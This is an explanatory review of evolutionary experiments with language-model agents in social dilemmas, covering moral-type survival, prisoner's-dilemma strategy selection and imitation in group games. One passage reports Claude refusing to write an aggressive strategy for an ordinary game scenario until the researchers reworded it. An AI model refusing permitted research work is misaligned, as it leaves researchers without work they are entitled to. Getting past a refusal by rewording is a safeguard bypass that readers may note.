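- **Universal** agents care about everyone, including those who have harmed them, and never rob or fight.
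- **Reciprocal** agents care about those who would care about them in return.
- **Kin-focused** agents care only about relatives and may rob or kill others.
- **Selfish** agents want to live long and have many children, but do nothing to help the children survive.

Agents have health points, which they lose over time and regain by gathering plants or hunting. Killing an animal quickly usually takes about four hunters. The hunter that strikes the final blow receives all the food and can share it. Agents can also give health to one another, talk, rob and fight. They die of old age by age 20. Founders start at age 10, so a type can last the full 80 steps only through its descendants.

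A child inherits its parent's type without mutation. Mutation bias therefore cannot affect the result, but no new type can evolve either. Selection only changes how many agents of each type there are.

In the baseline condition, food is plentiful, agents have two rounds of social interaction before each round of hunting and gathering, and all agents can see each other's moral types. The other conditions each change one of these settings. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members at the end. Several types can survive the same run.

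| Condition | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish | No survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One social round | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden moral types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues explain that kin-focused agents did well in the baseline because they accepted help from universal agents and gave the surplus to their families. Giving to family could be fatal when help was harder to arrange. In one run with a single social round, a kin-focused parent fell from 15 health points to 5 by having a child, gave the child 2 of those points and starved. The child died soon afterwards.

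Kin-focused agents show the clearest contrast in the table. They survived six of the eight baseline runs and none of the eight runs with scarce food or one social round. If the conditions made no difference, all six survivals would fall in the baseline about once in 286 times. Reciprocal agents survived only one more run than universal agents in each of the two harsher conditions. Universal agents survived every run with hidden types and half of the baseline runs, but a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 14 per cent of the time.

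Conclusions from so few runs can easily change. An abstract on a co-author's website, under the title *Morality*, makes two claims that don't fit the table. It states that kin-focused morality dominates when agents have limited perception of others' morals, and that higher communication costs favour selfishness.

The baseline result held with both base models. Kin-focused agents were the most frequent survivors, surviving seven of eight runs with Qwen 3.5 and five of eight with Kimi K2.5.

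### How far the prompts fixed the result

Selfish agents' poor record is due in large part to how the type is defined. Children start with 3 health points, and Zhou and colleagues explain that they usually need help to survive, but the selfish prompt tells parents not to give it. The researchers chose this definition because a purely selfish agent would have no reason to reproduce, while one that cared for its children would resemble a kin-focused agent. Selfish lines still lasted to the end in four of the 20 runs. Giving newborns enough health to survive alone would show how selfish agents fare without this handicap.

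In their prompts, Zhou and colleagues also encouraged agents to punish unfair sharing. Each agent had to record in a structured memory whether a hunter was a free-rider and how to retaliate. They also instructed agents to start planning retaliation if a successful hunter had not shared after three steps. The retaliation therefore did not arise entirely from the agents' own reasoning, although Zhou and colleagues present it as emergent.

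Other behaviour went beyond the instructions. In a run with scarce food, one selfish agent repeatedly attacked the other because it considered a fellow selfish agent its most dangerous competitor. The selfish prompt allowed fighting but did not single out other selfish agents as enemies.

GPT-5, acting as a judge, used agents' behaviour to identify which of the four types they had been assigned, with 89 per cent accuracy. The agents therefore mostly behaved as assigned, but GPT-5 Mini did not always follow the prompts literally. In separate tests, universal agents were more likely to give life-saving health to relatives than to strangers, although their prompt told them to care about everyone.

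In a follow-up study by members of the same team, the agents' dispositions could change. *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?* (Liao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents tended to adapt their values to those of an apparently successful role model, and that values in the group soon converged. Values could then spread through a population even if the agents who first held them left no descendants.

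## Prisoner's-dilemma strategies under selection

Agents in Suzuki and Arita's populations inherited personality descriptions that a model kept rewriting, so a bias in the rewriting could build up over generations. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) ruled this out in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* by having the model write all its strategies before selection began.

### Strategies written in advance

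The game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 1,000 rounds per match. In each round, both players earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

Willis and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the three base models in the donor-game experiment. They told each model to adopt one of three "attitudes" (aggressive, cooperative or neutral), and it wrote 25 strategies in ordinary language for each. GPT-4o then turned all the strategies, including Claude's, into short Python programs, which played the matches without further input from a model.

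The researchers obtained a separate set of strategies with each of three prompts:

- The direct prompt explains the game and asks for a strategy.
- The self-critique prompt asks the model to list the weaknesses of a strategy it wrote under the direct prompt, then rewrite it.
- The scenario prompt describes an equivalent situation, such as a trade negotiation, without the vocabulary of game theory. The model writes a plan for it and then adapts the plan to the game.

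In one early scenario, scientists could hide their findings from a colleague. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for this scenario, but complied after Willis and colleagues changed the scientists to commercial engineers.

Each of the 12 agents in a population has an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. For every match, an agent draws its strategy at random from the 25 programs for its attitude. After all pairs have played, a Moran process based on total payoffs replaces one agent, and the cycle repeats until one attitude has taken over the population. Some runs start with four agents of each attitude, and others start with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents.

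Each copy keeps its parent's attitude and draws from the same 25 programs. No model rewrites anything between generations, so mutation bias cannot affect the result, and selection cannot produce a better strategy than those in the original set. The model's leanings affect the process only when it writes the strategies, but they can still decide the outcome. If it writes weak aggressive strategies, selection will remove them, and if it writes cooperative strategies when told to be neutral, selection has little variation to act on.

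Exact copying also provides a benchmark for chance. If payoffs had no effect, aggressive agents would take over in 33 per cent of runs from an equal start and 67 per cent from an aggressive majority.

### A tipping point for aggression

With the direct prompt and equal starting numbers, aggressive agents took over in 14 of 100 runs with GPT-4o and 4 of 100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they started as the majority, they took over in 66 per cent of runs with GPT-4o and 36 per cent with Claude.

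GPT-4o's payoffs explain why the starting mix mattered so much. Against a cooperative opponent, a cooperative agent earned 3.00 points per round and an aggressive agent earned 2.09. Against an aggressive opponent, a cooperative agent earned only 1.55 and an aggressive agent earned 1.81. Cooperative agents therefore score higher when most agents are cooperative or neutral, and aggressive agents score higher when nearly all are aggressive.

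These payoffs put the tipping point at eight aggressive agents out of twelve, where aggressive agents and the rest both average about 1.94 points per round. The aggressive majority in the experiment started at exactly this size, and the takeover rate of 66 per cent is almost the same as the chance benchmark. With Claude, a lone cooperative agent among aggressive ones was also at a disadvantage, but the aggressive agents earned so little that small groups of cooperative and neutral agents could displace them more easily.

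### Four newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar applied the method in May 2026 to GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. He kept the 25 strategies per attitude and the 12 agents, but ran the Moran process 500 times per condition. In the conditions with noise, each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping.

The table shows how often each attitude took over from an equal start, and how often the aggressive attitude took over in the other three conditions.

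| Base model | Prompt | Equal start: aggressive / cooperative / neutral | Equal start with noise: aggressive | Aggressive majority: aggressive | Aggressive majority with noise: aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance benchmark | | 33 / 33 / 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | direct | 2 / 49 / 49% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| | scenario | 5 / 48 / 47% | 28% | 32% | 64% |
| | self-critique | 23 / 39 / 38% | 29% | 59% | 62% |
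| Gemini 2.5 Flash | direct | 2 / 49 / 48% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| | scenario | 24 / 47 / 30% | 40% | 65% | 77% |
| | self-critique | 21 / 47 / 32% | 36% | 56% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | direct | 14 / 42 / 45% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| | scenario | 19 / 43 / 38% | 36% | 60% | 70% |
| | self-critique | 27 / 40 / 33% | 32% | 62% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | direct | 2 / 53 / 45% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| | scenario | 12 / 45 / 43% | 31% | 46% | 66% |
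| | self-critique | 4 / 70 / 26% | 25% | 28% | 60% |

Without noise, aggressive agents always took over less often than they would by chance. Their low payoffs are enough to explain this. With the direct prompt, two aggressive Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents never cooperated with each other, so each earned 1.00 point per round. An aggressive agent earned about 1.88 against a cooperative or neutral one, and a cooperative agent earned 1.89 against an aggressive one. Two cooperative agents earned 2.98 each.

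The takeover rate follows from such payoffs by a standard formula. Treat cooperative and neutral agents as one type, since they earn almost the same. Let g₁ be the ratio of their average payoff to that of an aggressive agent when the population contains one aggressive agent, g₂ the ratio when it contains two, and so on. At each step, a population with i aggressive agents is gᵢ times as likely to lose one as to gain one. The chance that four aggressive agents take over a population of 12 is then

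(1 + g₁ + g₁g₂ + g₁g₂g₃) / (1 + g₁ + g₁g₂ + … + g₁g₂⋯g₁₁).

If every ratio is 1, the formula gives 4/12, the chance benchmark. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the direct prompt, the ratios lie between 1.54 and 1.75, and the formula gives 1.7 per cent. With eight aggressive agents, it gives 12.7 per cent. These figures are close to the 2 and 12 per cent in Zúñiga Bolívar's runs, so selection on payoffs is enough to explain why aggression failed in these populations.

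### Cooperative or neutral winners

Once the aggressive agents are gone, random drift mostly determines whether the cooperative or the neutral attitude takes over, because neither has a meaningful advantage. Willis and colleagues had already noticed that the strategies in both groups usually cooperate in the first round and then follow something close to tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. When these strategies play each other, they cooperate in almost every round and earn about 3 points.

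If two equal types start with four agents each, drift should give each type half of the runs that the aggressive agents do not win. With the direct prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive agents won 2 per cent of runs, so the other two types should each win 49 per cent. The results were close to this, with the neutral attitude winning 4 more runs than the other type out of 500.

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the newer models have a cooperative bias because the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. This count is a poor measure, and the low share of aggressive takeovers is much better evidence that cooperation succeeded. The gap between the cooperative and neutral shares is too large to attribute to chance in only three combinations (Gemini 2.5 Flash with the scenario and self-critique prompts, and GPT-5.4 Mini with self-critique). A neutral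 victory also counts as an exception to the cooperative bias, although a neutral population can be just as cooperative. In one of the two exceptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the direct prompt, neutral agents cooperated with each other 99.9 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.4 Mini's 70 per cent cooperative share after self-critique resulted from selection. Its cooperative agents earned 2.85 points with each other but only 2.31 against neutral ones, so cooperative and neutral agents no longer behaved alike and selection could favour one attitude over the other.

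A later study confirms that the narrow victories are fragile. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four Chinese models, and the cooperative attitude won most often in six of twelve combinations. He then had a different model translate 8 of the 75 strategies in each set into code and ran the Moran process again. The winner changed in five combinations, always between cooperative and neutral, and cooperative now won most often in nine. Rerunning the original programs might also have changed some of these winners, because two of the combinations had been exact ties at the published precision.

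### What self-critique changed

Asking the models to criticise and rewrite their strategies made aggression more successful. From an equal start, aggressive takeover rose from 2 to 23 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2 to 21 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 14 to 27 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It rose from 4 to 16 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original experiment. The increases for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini were small enough to be due to chance.

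Willis and colleagues warn that self-critique could be dangerous for this reason, and Zúñiga Bolívar repeats the warning. But the rewritten aggressive strategies succeed largely because they are less aggressive. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference in cooperation rates between cooperative and aggressive strategies shrank from 56 to 16 percentage points. Two aggressive agents playing each other earned 2.43 points each per round instead of 1.00, because they often cooperated.

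An aggressive takeover is therefore much less harmful with self-critique than with the direct prompt. If neutral agents earn about as much as cooperative ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 populations that start with equal numbers of each type would end up averaging about 2.9 points per round with the direct prompt and 2.8 with self-critique. Aggressive takeovers are more than ten times as common with self-critique, but average earnings would be only about 4 per cent lower.

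### What noise changed

Random errors hurt strategies that rely on retaliation. Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes each earn 3 points per round. After a mistaken defection, they take turns retaliating until another mistake ends the cycle. In the long run, all four combinations of moves are equally common, and each player earns (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round on average.

Errors also help a player who always tries to defect against tit-for-tat. Its payoff rises from almost exactly 1 point per round without errors to about 1.6 with a 10 per cent error rate, because the tit-for-tat player sometimes cooperates by mistake or copies the defector's accidental cooperation. Errors at this rate therefore reduce the payoff for cooperating with tit-for-tat from three times the payoff for defecting to about 1.4 times.

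The models' strategies showed a similar loss in the experiment by Willis and colleagues, where noise reduced the payoff of two cooperative agents from 3.00 to 2.62 with GPT-4o and from 2.99 to 2.07 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the direct prompt. With the scenario prompt, Claude's payoff fell only from 2.64 to 2.51. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise can also disguise deliberate aggression, since players cannot tell an attempt at exploitation from an accident.

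In Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, noise made aggressive takeover from an equal start more common in all twelve combinations of model and prompt, raising the average from 13 to 29 per cent. When the population started with an aggressive majority, the average rose from 42 to 65 per cent. Both averages with noise are close to the chance benchmarks of 33 and 67 per cent, so noise mostly weakened selection against aggression rather than creating selection for it.

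Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception. With an aggressive majority and noise, its aggressive agents took over in 77 per cent of runs with the scenario prompt and 73 per cent with self-critique, rates that chance would not easily produce. Gemini 3.1 Pro also exceeded the benchmark with the scenario prompt, at 70 per cent. Zúñiga Bolívar overlooks this result, though the excess could be due to chance.

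### One set of strategies per model

Running the Moran process 500 times reduces the effect of chance on copying and removal, but every run draws on the same 25 programs per attitude. A new set of programs from the same model might change its results by more than the published margins of error, which cover only chance within the Moran process. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges that his findings apply to these particular sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies did better than those of the other three models under the direct prompt, but his tests don't establish that another 25 from Gemini would also do better.

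The extension has a single author and covers only four models, two of which, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, are their companies' lighter versions. In the first version of the paper, two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's three sets mistakenly contained only 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75. Zúñiga Bolívar replaced them in the second version, which raised the count of cooperative victories from nine to ten.

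He also had each model translate its own strategies into code, so a weak result might reflect poor programming instead of poor strategy. Both of his papers wrongly attribute this feature to the original experiment, in which GPT-4o wrote all the code. *Not a Monolith* avoided the programming problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini translate the strategies of all four Chinese models. With the direct prompt and an equal start, aggressive agents took over in 9 per cent of runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8 per cent with GLM-5.1, 2 per cent with Kimi K2.5 and 1 per cent with Qwen3-Max.

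Zúñiga Bolívar describes Kimi and Qwen as resistant to aggressive takeover and the other two models as prone to it. Results from the other prompts do not support this division. With the scenario prompt, the takeover rate was 18 per cent for Kimi, 14 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. Under the direct prompt, with an aggressive majority and noise, Qwen's aggressive agents took over in 77 per cent of runs, more often than DeepSeek's or Kimi's.

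In the May study, the choice of prompt mattered more than the provider, although he calls provider identity the strongest correlate of the results. With the direct prompt, the four models' rates of aggressive takeover from an equal start ranged from 2 to 14 per cent, with the two Google models at opposite ends of that range. Changing the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 2 to 24 per cent.

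A model can have a low rate of aggressive takeover without being inclined to cooperate. Qwen3-Max had the lowest rate with the direct prompt because its aggressive strategies were the most extreme. They never cooperated, and against cooperative agents they earned 1.004 points per round, the average from 5 points in one round and 1 point in each of the other 999. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated with cooperative agents 63 per cent of the time and took over more often.

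### Models that choose every move

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), models chose each move during play instead of writing a strategy in advance. Over seven evolutionary tournaments, they made 31,949 decisions and gave a short written reason for each. The models played one another and ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat. In the last tournament, the only players besides the models were a random player and a program that guesses an opponent's strategy from the opponent's moves.

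The prompt included the payoffs, the previous moves and the chance that the match would end after each round. This chance was 10, 25 or 75 per cent, giving average match lengths of about 10, 4 and 1.3 rounds. The length matters because the other player can retaliate against a defection only if the match continues. Suppose the other player cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. If the chance of ending is p, cooperating throughout earns 3/p points on average, while defecting throughout earns 5 + (1 − p)/p.

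| Chance of ending after each round | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

Each tournament had five phases. After a phase, Payne and Alloui-Cros multiplied the number of copies of each player by the square of its score relative to the average, rounded the result and restored the original total. Copies of a model were identical, so this experiment also had no rewriting. But a model could respond to what the other players did, unlike the programs in Willis and colleagues' experiment.

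The table shows the share of cooperative moves and the number of copies in the first and last phases. The older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones were GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Tournament | OpenAI: cooperation | OpenAI: copies | Google: cooperation | Google: copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | 81% | 2 → 2 | 63% | 2 → 2 |
| Older models, 25% | 80% | 2 → 2 | 47% | 2 → 2 |
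| Newer models, 10% | 88% | 2 → 3 | 85% | 2 → 2 |
| Newer models, 25% | 87% | 2 → 2 | 77% | 2 → 2 |
| Newer models, 75% | 96% | 2 → 0 | 2% | 2 → 16 |
| Newer models, 10%, random players added | 87% | 2 → 2 | 84% | 2 → 3 |
| Three companies' models, 10% | 96% | 4 → 3 | 93% | 4 → 6 |

Claude 3 Haiku, which took part only in the last tournament, cooperated in 96 per cent of its moves and grew from four copies to five. It was also the most forgiving. After cooperating with a player that defected, it cooperated again 63 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for GPT-4o Mini and 9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

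Gemini and GPT-4o Mini differed most when matches were very short. Gemini switched almost entirely to defection, in line with the calculation above, while GPT-4o Mini cooperated even more than before and was gone by the third phase. The final population consisted of 16 Gemini agents and 8 copies of a tit-for-tat variant that starts by defecting. These players almost always defected against one another, so scores fell to about 1 point per player per round.

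Payne and Alloui-Cros take the written reasons as evidence that the models chose their moves by reasoning. In the sample they analysed, when matches had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated only once after mentioning match length. In that case it had miscalculated the average length as four rounds, which would have made cooperation sensible. This suggests that the stated reasoning influenced the move, though one case cannot establish that for thousands of others.

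The tournaments provide less evidence about selection. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each one only once, and rounding hid moderate differences in payoff. A player with two copies had to score about 12 per cent above average to gain a third, or about 13 per cent below average to lose one. In the tournament with newer models and a 25 per cent chance of ending, no player gained or lost a copy. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as a stable balance between strategies, but rounding alone could have produced it.

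### Do the provider rankings agree?

The rankings partly contradict one another. In the donor game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cooperative, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, OpenAI's models always cooperated more than Google's. In Zúñiga Bolívar's extension, GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest average rate of aggressive takeover from an equal start (6 per cent), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (10 per cent), Gemini 2.5 Flash (16 per cent) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (20 per cent).

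Willis and colleagues' experiment allows the fairest comparison with the donor game because it used two of the same models. With the direct prompt, aggression succeeded less often with Claude 3.5 Sonnet than with GPT-4o, which matches the models' order in the donor game. With the other two prompts, the two models had almost the same results from an equal start.

Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that OpenAI's position changed because its models changed. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, shows that such changes can be large. He tested 25 models in repeated games without selection, usually with a stated length of ten rounds. Cooperation fell from 50 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. A ranking of companies can therefore reverse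 within a few model releases.

In Affonso's study, the four larger Claude models cooperated 69 to 72 per cent of the time, and the two smaller ones about 40 per cent. These figures are hard to compare because the larger models played only against fixed strategies, while the smaller ones also played against other language models.

The same model can behave very differently across experiments, so newer models are not the whole explanation. GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 50 per cent of moves in Affonso's games but in at least 87 per cent in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 29 per cent of moves in Affonso's games and in at least 77 per cent in the tournaments, except when matches were very short. Affonso's players knew which round would be the last and chose between options labelled with arbitrary letters. Payne and Alloui-Cros's players never knew when a match would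 end, had to explain each move, and chose between C and D, the usual letters for cooperating and defecting.

The donor game differs even more. A generous donor relies on third parties for a reward, whereas a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can reward or punish its partner directly, using famous strategies such as tit-for-tat that appear often in training data. Donor-game agents also receive no instruction about how cooperative to be. In the experiments by Willis and colleagues and by Zúñiga Bolívar, the prompt assigns the attitude, and the result depends on how well the model's aggressive strategies perform against its cooperative and neutral ones.

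## Imitation among hundreds of agents

A player in the prisoner's dilemma can respond to a defector by defecting without hurting anyone else, but in a larger group, a player who stops contributing also hurts the other contributors. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the method of the 2025 prisoner's-dilemma experiment to these group games. They put 512 simulated users into groups of 4 or 64 and let them switch to the kinds of agent that earned their peers more.

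The agents' base models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. For each of three games, each model wrote 512 collective and 512 selfish strategies in ordinary language, then translated them into code. This produced 9,216 programs, which played without further input from a model. The prompts used four words for the collective attitude ("altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" and "prosocial") and four for the selfish one ("individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" and "selfish"). The 2025 experiment had only 25 strategies per attitude, so a few odd ones could shift the average payoff. With 512, the sampling error in that average is about four and a half times smaller.

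All three games last a known number of rounds, and players have two options in each round, to cooperate or to defect.

- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or puts it into a common project. The project multiplies all contributions and pays out equal shares to everyone, including players who gave nothing.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, players pay into a fund. If the fund misses its target, everyone risks losing what they kept.
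- In the common pool resource game, players harvest from a stock that regrows, much like the villagers' lake in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. Cooperating means holding back.

After each round, players learn how many of their opponents cooperated but not which ones. They cannot communicate.

### Group size and the temptation to defect

In a public goods game with n players and a multiplier of k, a player's payoff in one round is

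(1 − c) + (k/n) × number of contributors,

where c is 1 if the player contributes and 0 if not. The table shows what this means with a multiplier of 2.

| | Group of 4 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the giver on a contribution of 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Net cost of contributing | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Payoff if nobody contributes | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff if everyone contributes | 2 | 2 |
| Payoff of a lone defector | 2.50 | 2.97 |

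Full cooperation is worth the same in both groups, but contributing costs a player almost twice as much in the larger one.

The number of players and the return on a contribution therefore change at the same time. Experiments with people have separated their effects. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, found that larger groups did worse when the individual return fell as the group grew. Isaac, Walker and Williams later held the return constant in groups of 4 to 100. According to *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, groups of 40 and 100 did better than groups of 4 and 10 at a return of 0.3, and size made no significant difference at 0.75. *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) found that cooperation rose with group size when the benefit grew in proportion to the number of players, but that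 group size on its own made people less likely to cooperate.

A group of 64 would need a multiplier of 32 to keep the return at 0.5. Willis and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 for both group sizes, so their results combine the effect of group size with the effect of a much lower return for each contributor.

In the collective-risk dilemma, a contribution benefits the giver only if it tips the fund over its target. Suppose a simplified game has one round, half of the group must contribute, and each player does so with a probability of 30 per cent. One player's choice then decides the outcome 44 per cent of the time in a group of 4, but only about 0.06 per cent of the time in a group of 64.

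### How selfish strategies behave

To compare the strategies, Willis and colleagues ran each program against every possible history of its opponents' moves in a four-player game of seven rounds. A player sees only how many opponents cooperated in each round, from 0 to 3, so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible histories before the last round. They call the resulting profiles behavioural fingerprints.

Selfish strategies from all three models almost always defected in the last round. Gemini's were far more likely than the others to cooperate in the first round. Collective strategies generally cooperated more than selfish ones, but Claude's selfish strategies for the common pool game cooperated more in later rounds than its collective ones. Willis and colleagues suggest that these selfish strategies had run the stock down earlier and had to let it recover.

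They also published the public goods strategy closest to the average for each model and attitude. The three selfish ones all defect in the first and last rounds but differ in between:

- **Claude Haiku 4.5:** After defecting in the second round too, contribute only if at least two opponents contributed in the round before. The probability of contributing is (m − 1)/n, where m is the number of opponents who did.
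- **GPT-5.4 Mini:** Contribute only after at least half of the opponents have contributed in two successive rounds and their number is not falling. After two successive rounds below half, never contribute again.
- **Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite:** After contributing, continue if the payoff was at least 1, which with a multiplier of 2 means that at least half of the group contributed. After defecting, contribute with a probability equal to the share of the group that did, provided it was at least half.

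If everyone in a group follows the same one of these rules, the group never contributes, because nobody goes first. The outcome in a selfish population therefore depends on how many of its other strategies open with a contribution.

Willis and colleagues tested this in self-play without any selection. All agents used the same model, and the researchers varied the mix of selfish and collective strategies. Gemini's populations held up best as the selfish share increased, especially in the public goods game. The researchers attribute this to the selfish Gemini strategies that cooperate in the first round.

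Such openings help small groups more than large ones. Suppose 40 per cent of agents contribute in the first round and all of them then follow the Gemini rule above. A group of 4 needs 2 contributors to continue and will have them about 52 per cent of the time, while a group of 64 needs 32 and will have them about 7 per cent of the time.

Cooperation in self-play can also come from a fixed habit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five models choose every move in a collective-risk game with six players and ten rounds. Each player started with 40 units, and the group had to put 120 into a shared fund to avoid the risk of disaster. If everyone pays an equal share, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of disaster, so reaching the target is better for the group only when p exceeds one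 half. Four of the five models paid about an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four paid even when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money.

Huynh and colleagues conclude that success in self-play does not show that a model can adapt. Copies of a model that always contributes can produce the same results as copies of one that responds to its partners. The fingerprints avoid this problem because they record how each program responds to every kind of opponent, including ones it would never meet in self-play.

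### What users copy

Each simulated user has a base model and an attitude, which gives six possible types. Users draw a strategy at random from the 512 for their type and play four games per generation in randomly formed groups. They then compare payoffs with other users and may copy another user's model and attitude under the Fermi rule. Willis and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with each run lasting up to 2,000 generations.

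A user who copies a successful peer receives a new draw from the same set of strategies, not the peer's own strategy. An unusually good program therefore cannot spread, and selection acts only on the average performance of each of the six types. As in the 2025 experiment, no model rewrites anything between generations, so mutation bias has no effect.

The setup represents people who notice that others get better results and switch to the same product and general instructions. Their new agent may still behave differently from the one that impressed them.

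### Which types spread

The table shows the welfare efficiency of the final populations. Welfare efficiency is a group's total payoff, rescaled from 0 (the worst possible total) to 1 (the best) and shown here as a percentage. The middle row is the main experiment, and the other two rows use weaker and stronger selection.

| Selection strength (β) | Public goods, 4 | Collective risk, 4 | Common pool, 4 | Public goods, 64 | Collective risk, 64 | Common pool, 64 |
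|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 71% | 67% | 83% | 19% | 26% | 24% |
| 1 | 65% | 57% | 91% | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| 4 | 49% | 56% | 94% | 1% | 24% | 8% |

In the public goods game, each contribution adds the same amount to the total, so efficiency equals the share of possible contributions that players made. Efficiency was 65 per cent in groups of 4 and 4 per cent in groups of 64. It is harder to interpret in the collective-risk dilemma, where players do worst if they pay into a fund that then misses its target. A population can therefore have an efficiency of 23 per cent and still miss the target every time. In groups of 64 with a selfish majority, no population of any model ever averted the disaster.

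Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini agents were the most successful type in two of the three large-group games. On average, they made up 65 per cent of the population in the public goods game and 80 per cent in the collective-risk dilemma. Without selection, each of the six types would average about 17 per cent. The next table shows each type's average share in a version with 16 games per generation instead of 4, which produced almost the same results.

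| Type | Public goods, 4 | Collective risk, 4 | Common pool, 4 | Public goods, 64 | Collective risk, 64 | Common pool, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, collective | 12% | 8% | 7% | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Claude, selfish | 26% | 37% | 1% | 6% | 6% | 36% |
| Gemini, collective | 19% | 4% | 42% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemini, selfish | 26% | 11% | 42% | 17% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT, collective | 8% | 7% | 6% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
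| GPT, selfish | 8% | 33% | 2% | 66% | 79% | 31% |

Willis and colleagues attribute GPT's success in the large collective-risk groups to its strategies defecting more often. When a group is going to miss its target anyway, whoever contributes least earns most. The published strategies for the public goods game suggest a similar explanation there. If 20 of 63 opponents contributed in the last round, the typical selfish Claude strategy contributes with a probability of about 30 per cent, at a net cost of 0.97, while the typical selfish GPT strategy does not contribute.

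Self-play results would not have predicted this outcome, because a model does well in self-play if its strategies do well together, as Gemini's do. Under imitation, a type spreads if it earns more than the other types in the population, even if everyone earns less as a result.

A selfish label is also a poor guide to how much an agent cooperates in a small group. In the public goods column for groups of 4, collective types add up to about 40 per cent of the population, but players made 63 per cent of possible contributions. Even if collective agents always contributed, selfish ones must have contributed at least 38 per cent of the time. The minimum is also 38 per cent for the runs with weaker and stronger selection.

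### Chance groupings and reciprocity

Random grouping sometimes produces groups made up entirely of collective agents, but this is much rarer when groups are large. If half of a population of 512 is collective, a group of 4 has about a 1 in 16 chance of being entirely collective, so about 8 of the 128 groups will be. For a group of 64, the chance is about 5 in 10²⁰. Even if 90 per cent of the population is collective, only about 1 in 850 groups of 64 has no selfish member, compared with two thirds of groups of 4.

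In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, Willis and colleagues attributed the success of collective agents in the small-group common pool game partly to groups made up entirely of these agents. These groups earned much more than others, so their members' types spread, which the researchers describe as group selection.

In the public goods game, however, random grouping alone would not be enough for cooperation to spread. Suppose each agent either always contributes or never does. In a group of 4, a contributor earns 0.5 less per round than it would by not contributing, whatever the others do. Both types meet nearly the same mix of partners on average, so non-contributors earn more and spread.

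Chance groupings can favour cooperation if agents respond to one another. Suppose half of the population never contributes and the other half contributes until someone in the group fails to. An agent of the second kind loses 0.5 by contributing in the first round. With a probability of 1/8, its three partners follow the same rule, and it then earns 1 more in every later round than it would in a group that had stopped contributing. Over T rounds, its expected advantage is

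(T − 1)/8 − 0.5,

which is positive if the game lasts more than five rounds. In a group of 64, the first contribution has a net cost of 0.97, and the chance that all 63 partners follow the same rule is 1 in 2⁶³. No game of realistic length could make up for that.

Large groups could keep cooperating under a more tolerant rule, such as contributing as long as half of the group does. But then a single defector can usually keep its own contribution without causing others to stop. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) describes the same difficulty in human evolution, since existing models suggested that altruistic cooperation among non-relatives was stable only in small groups.

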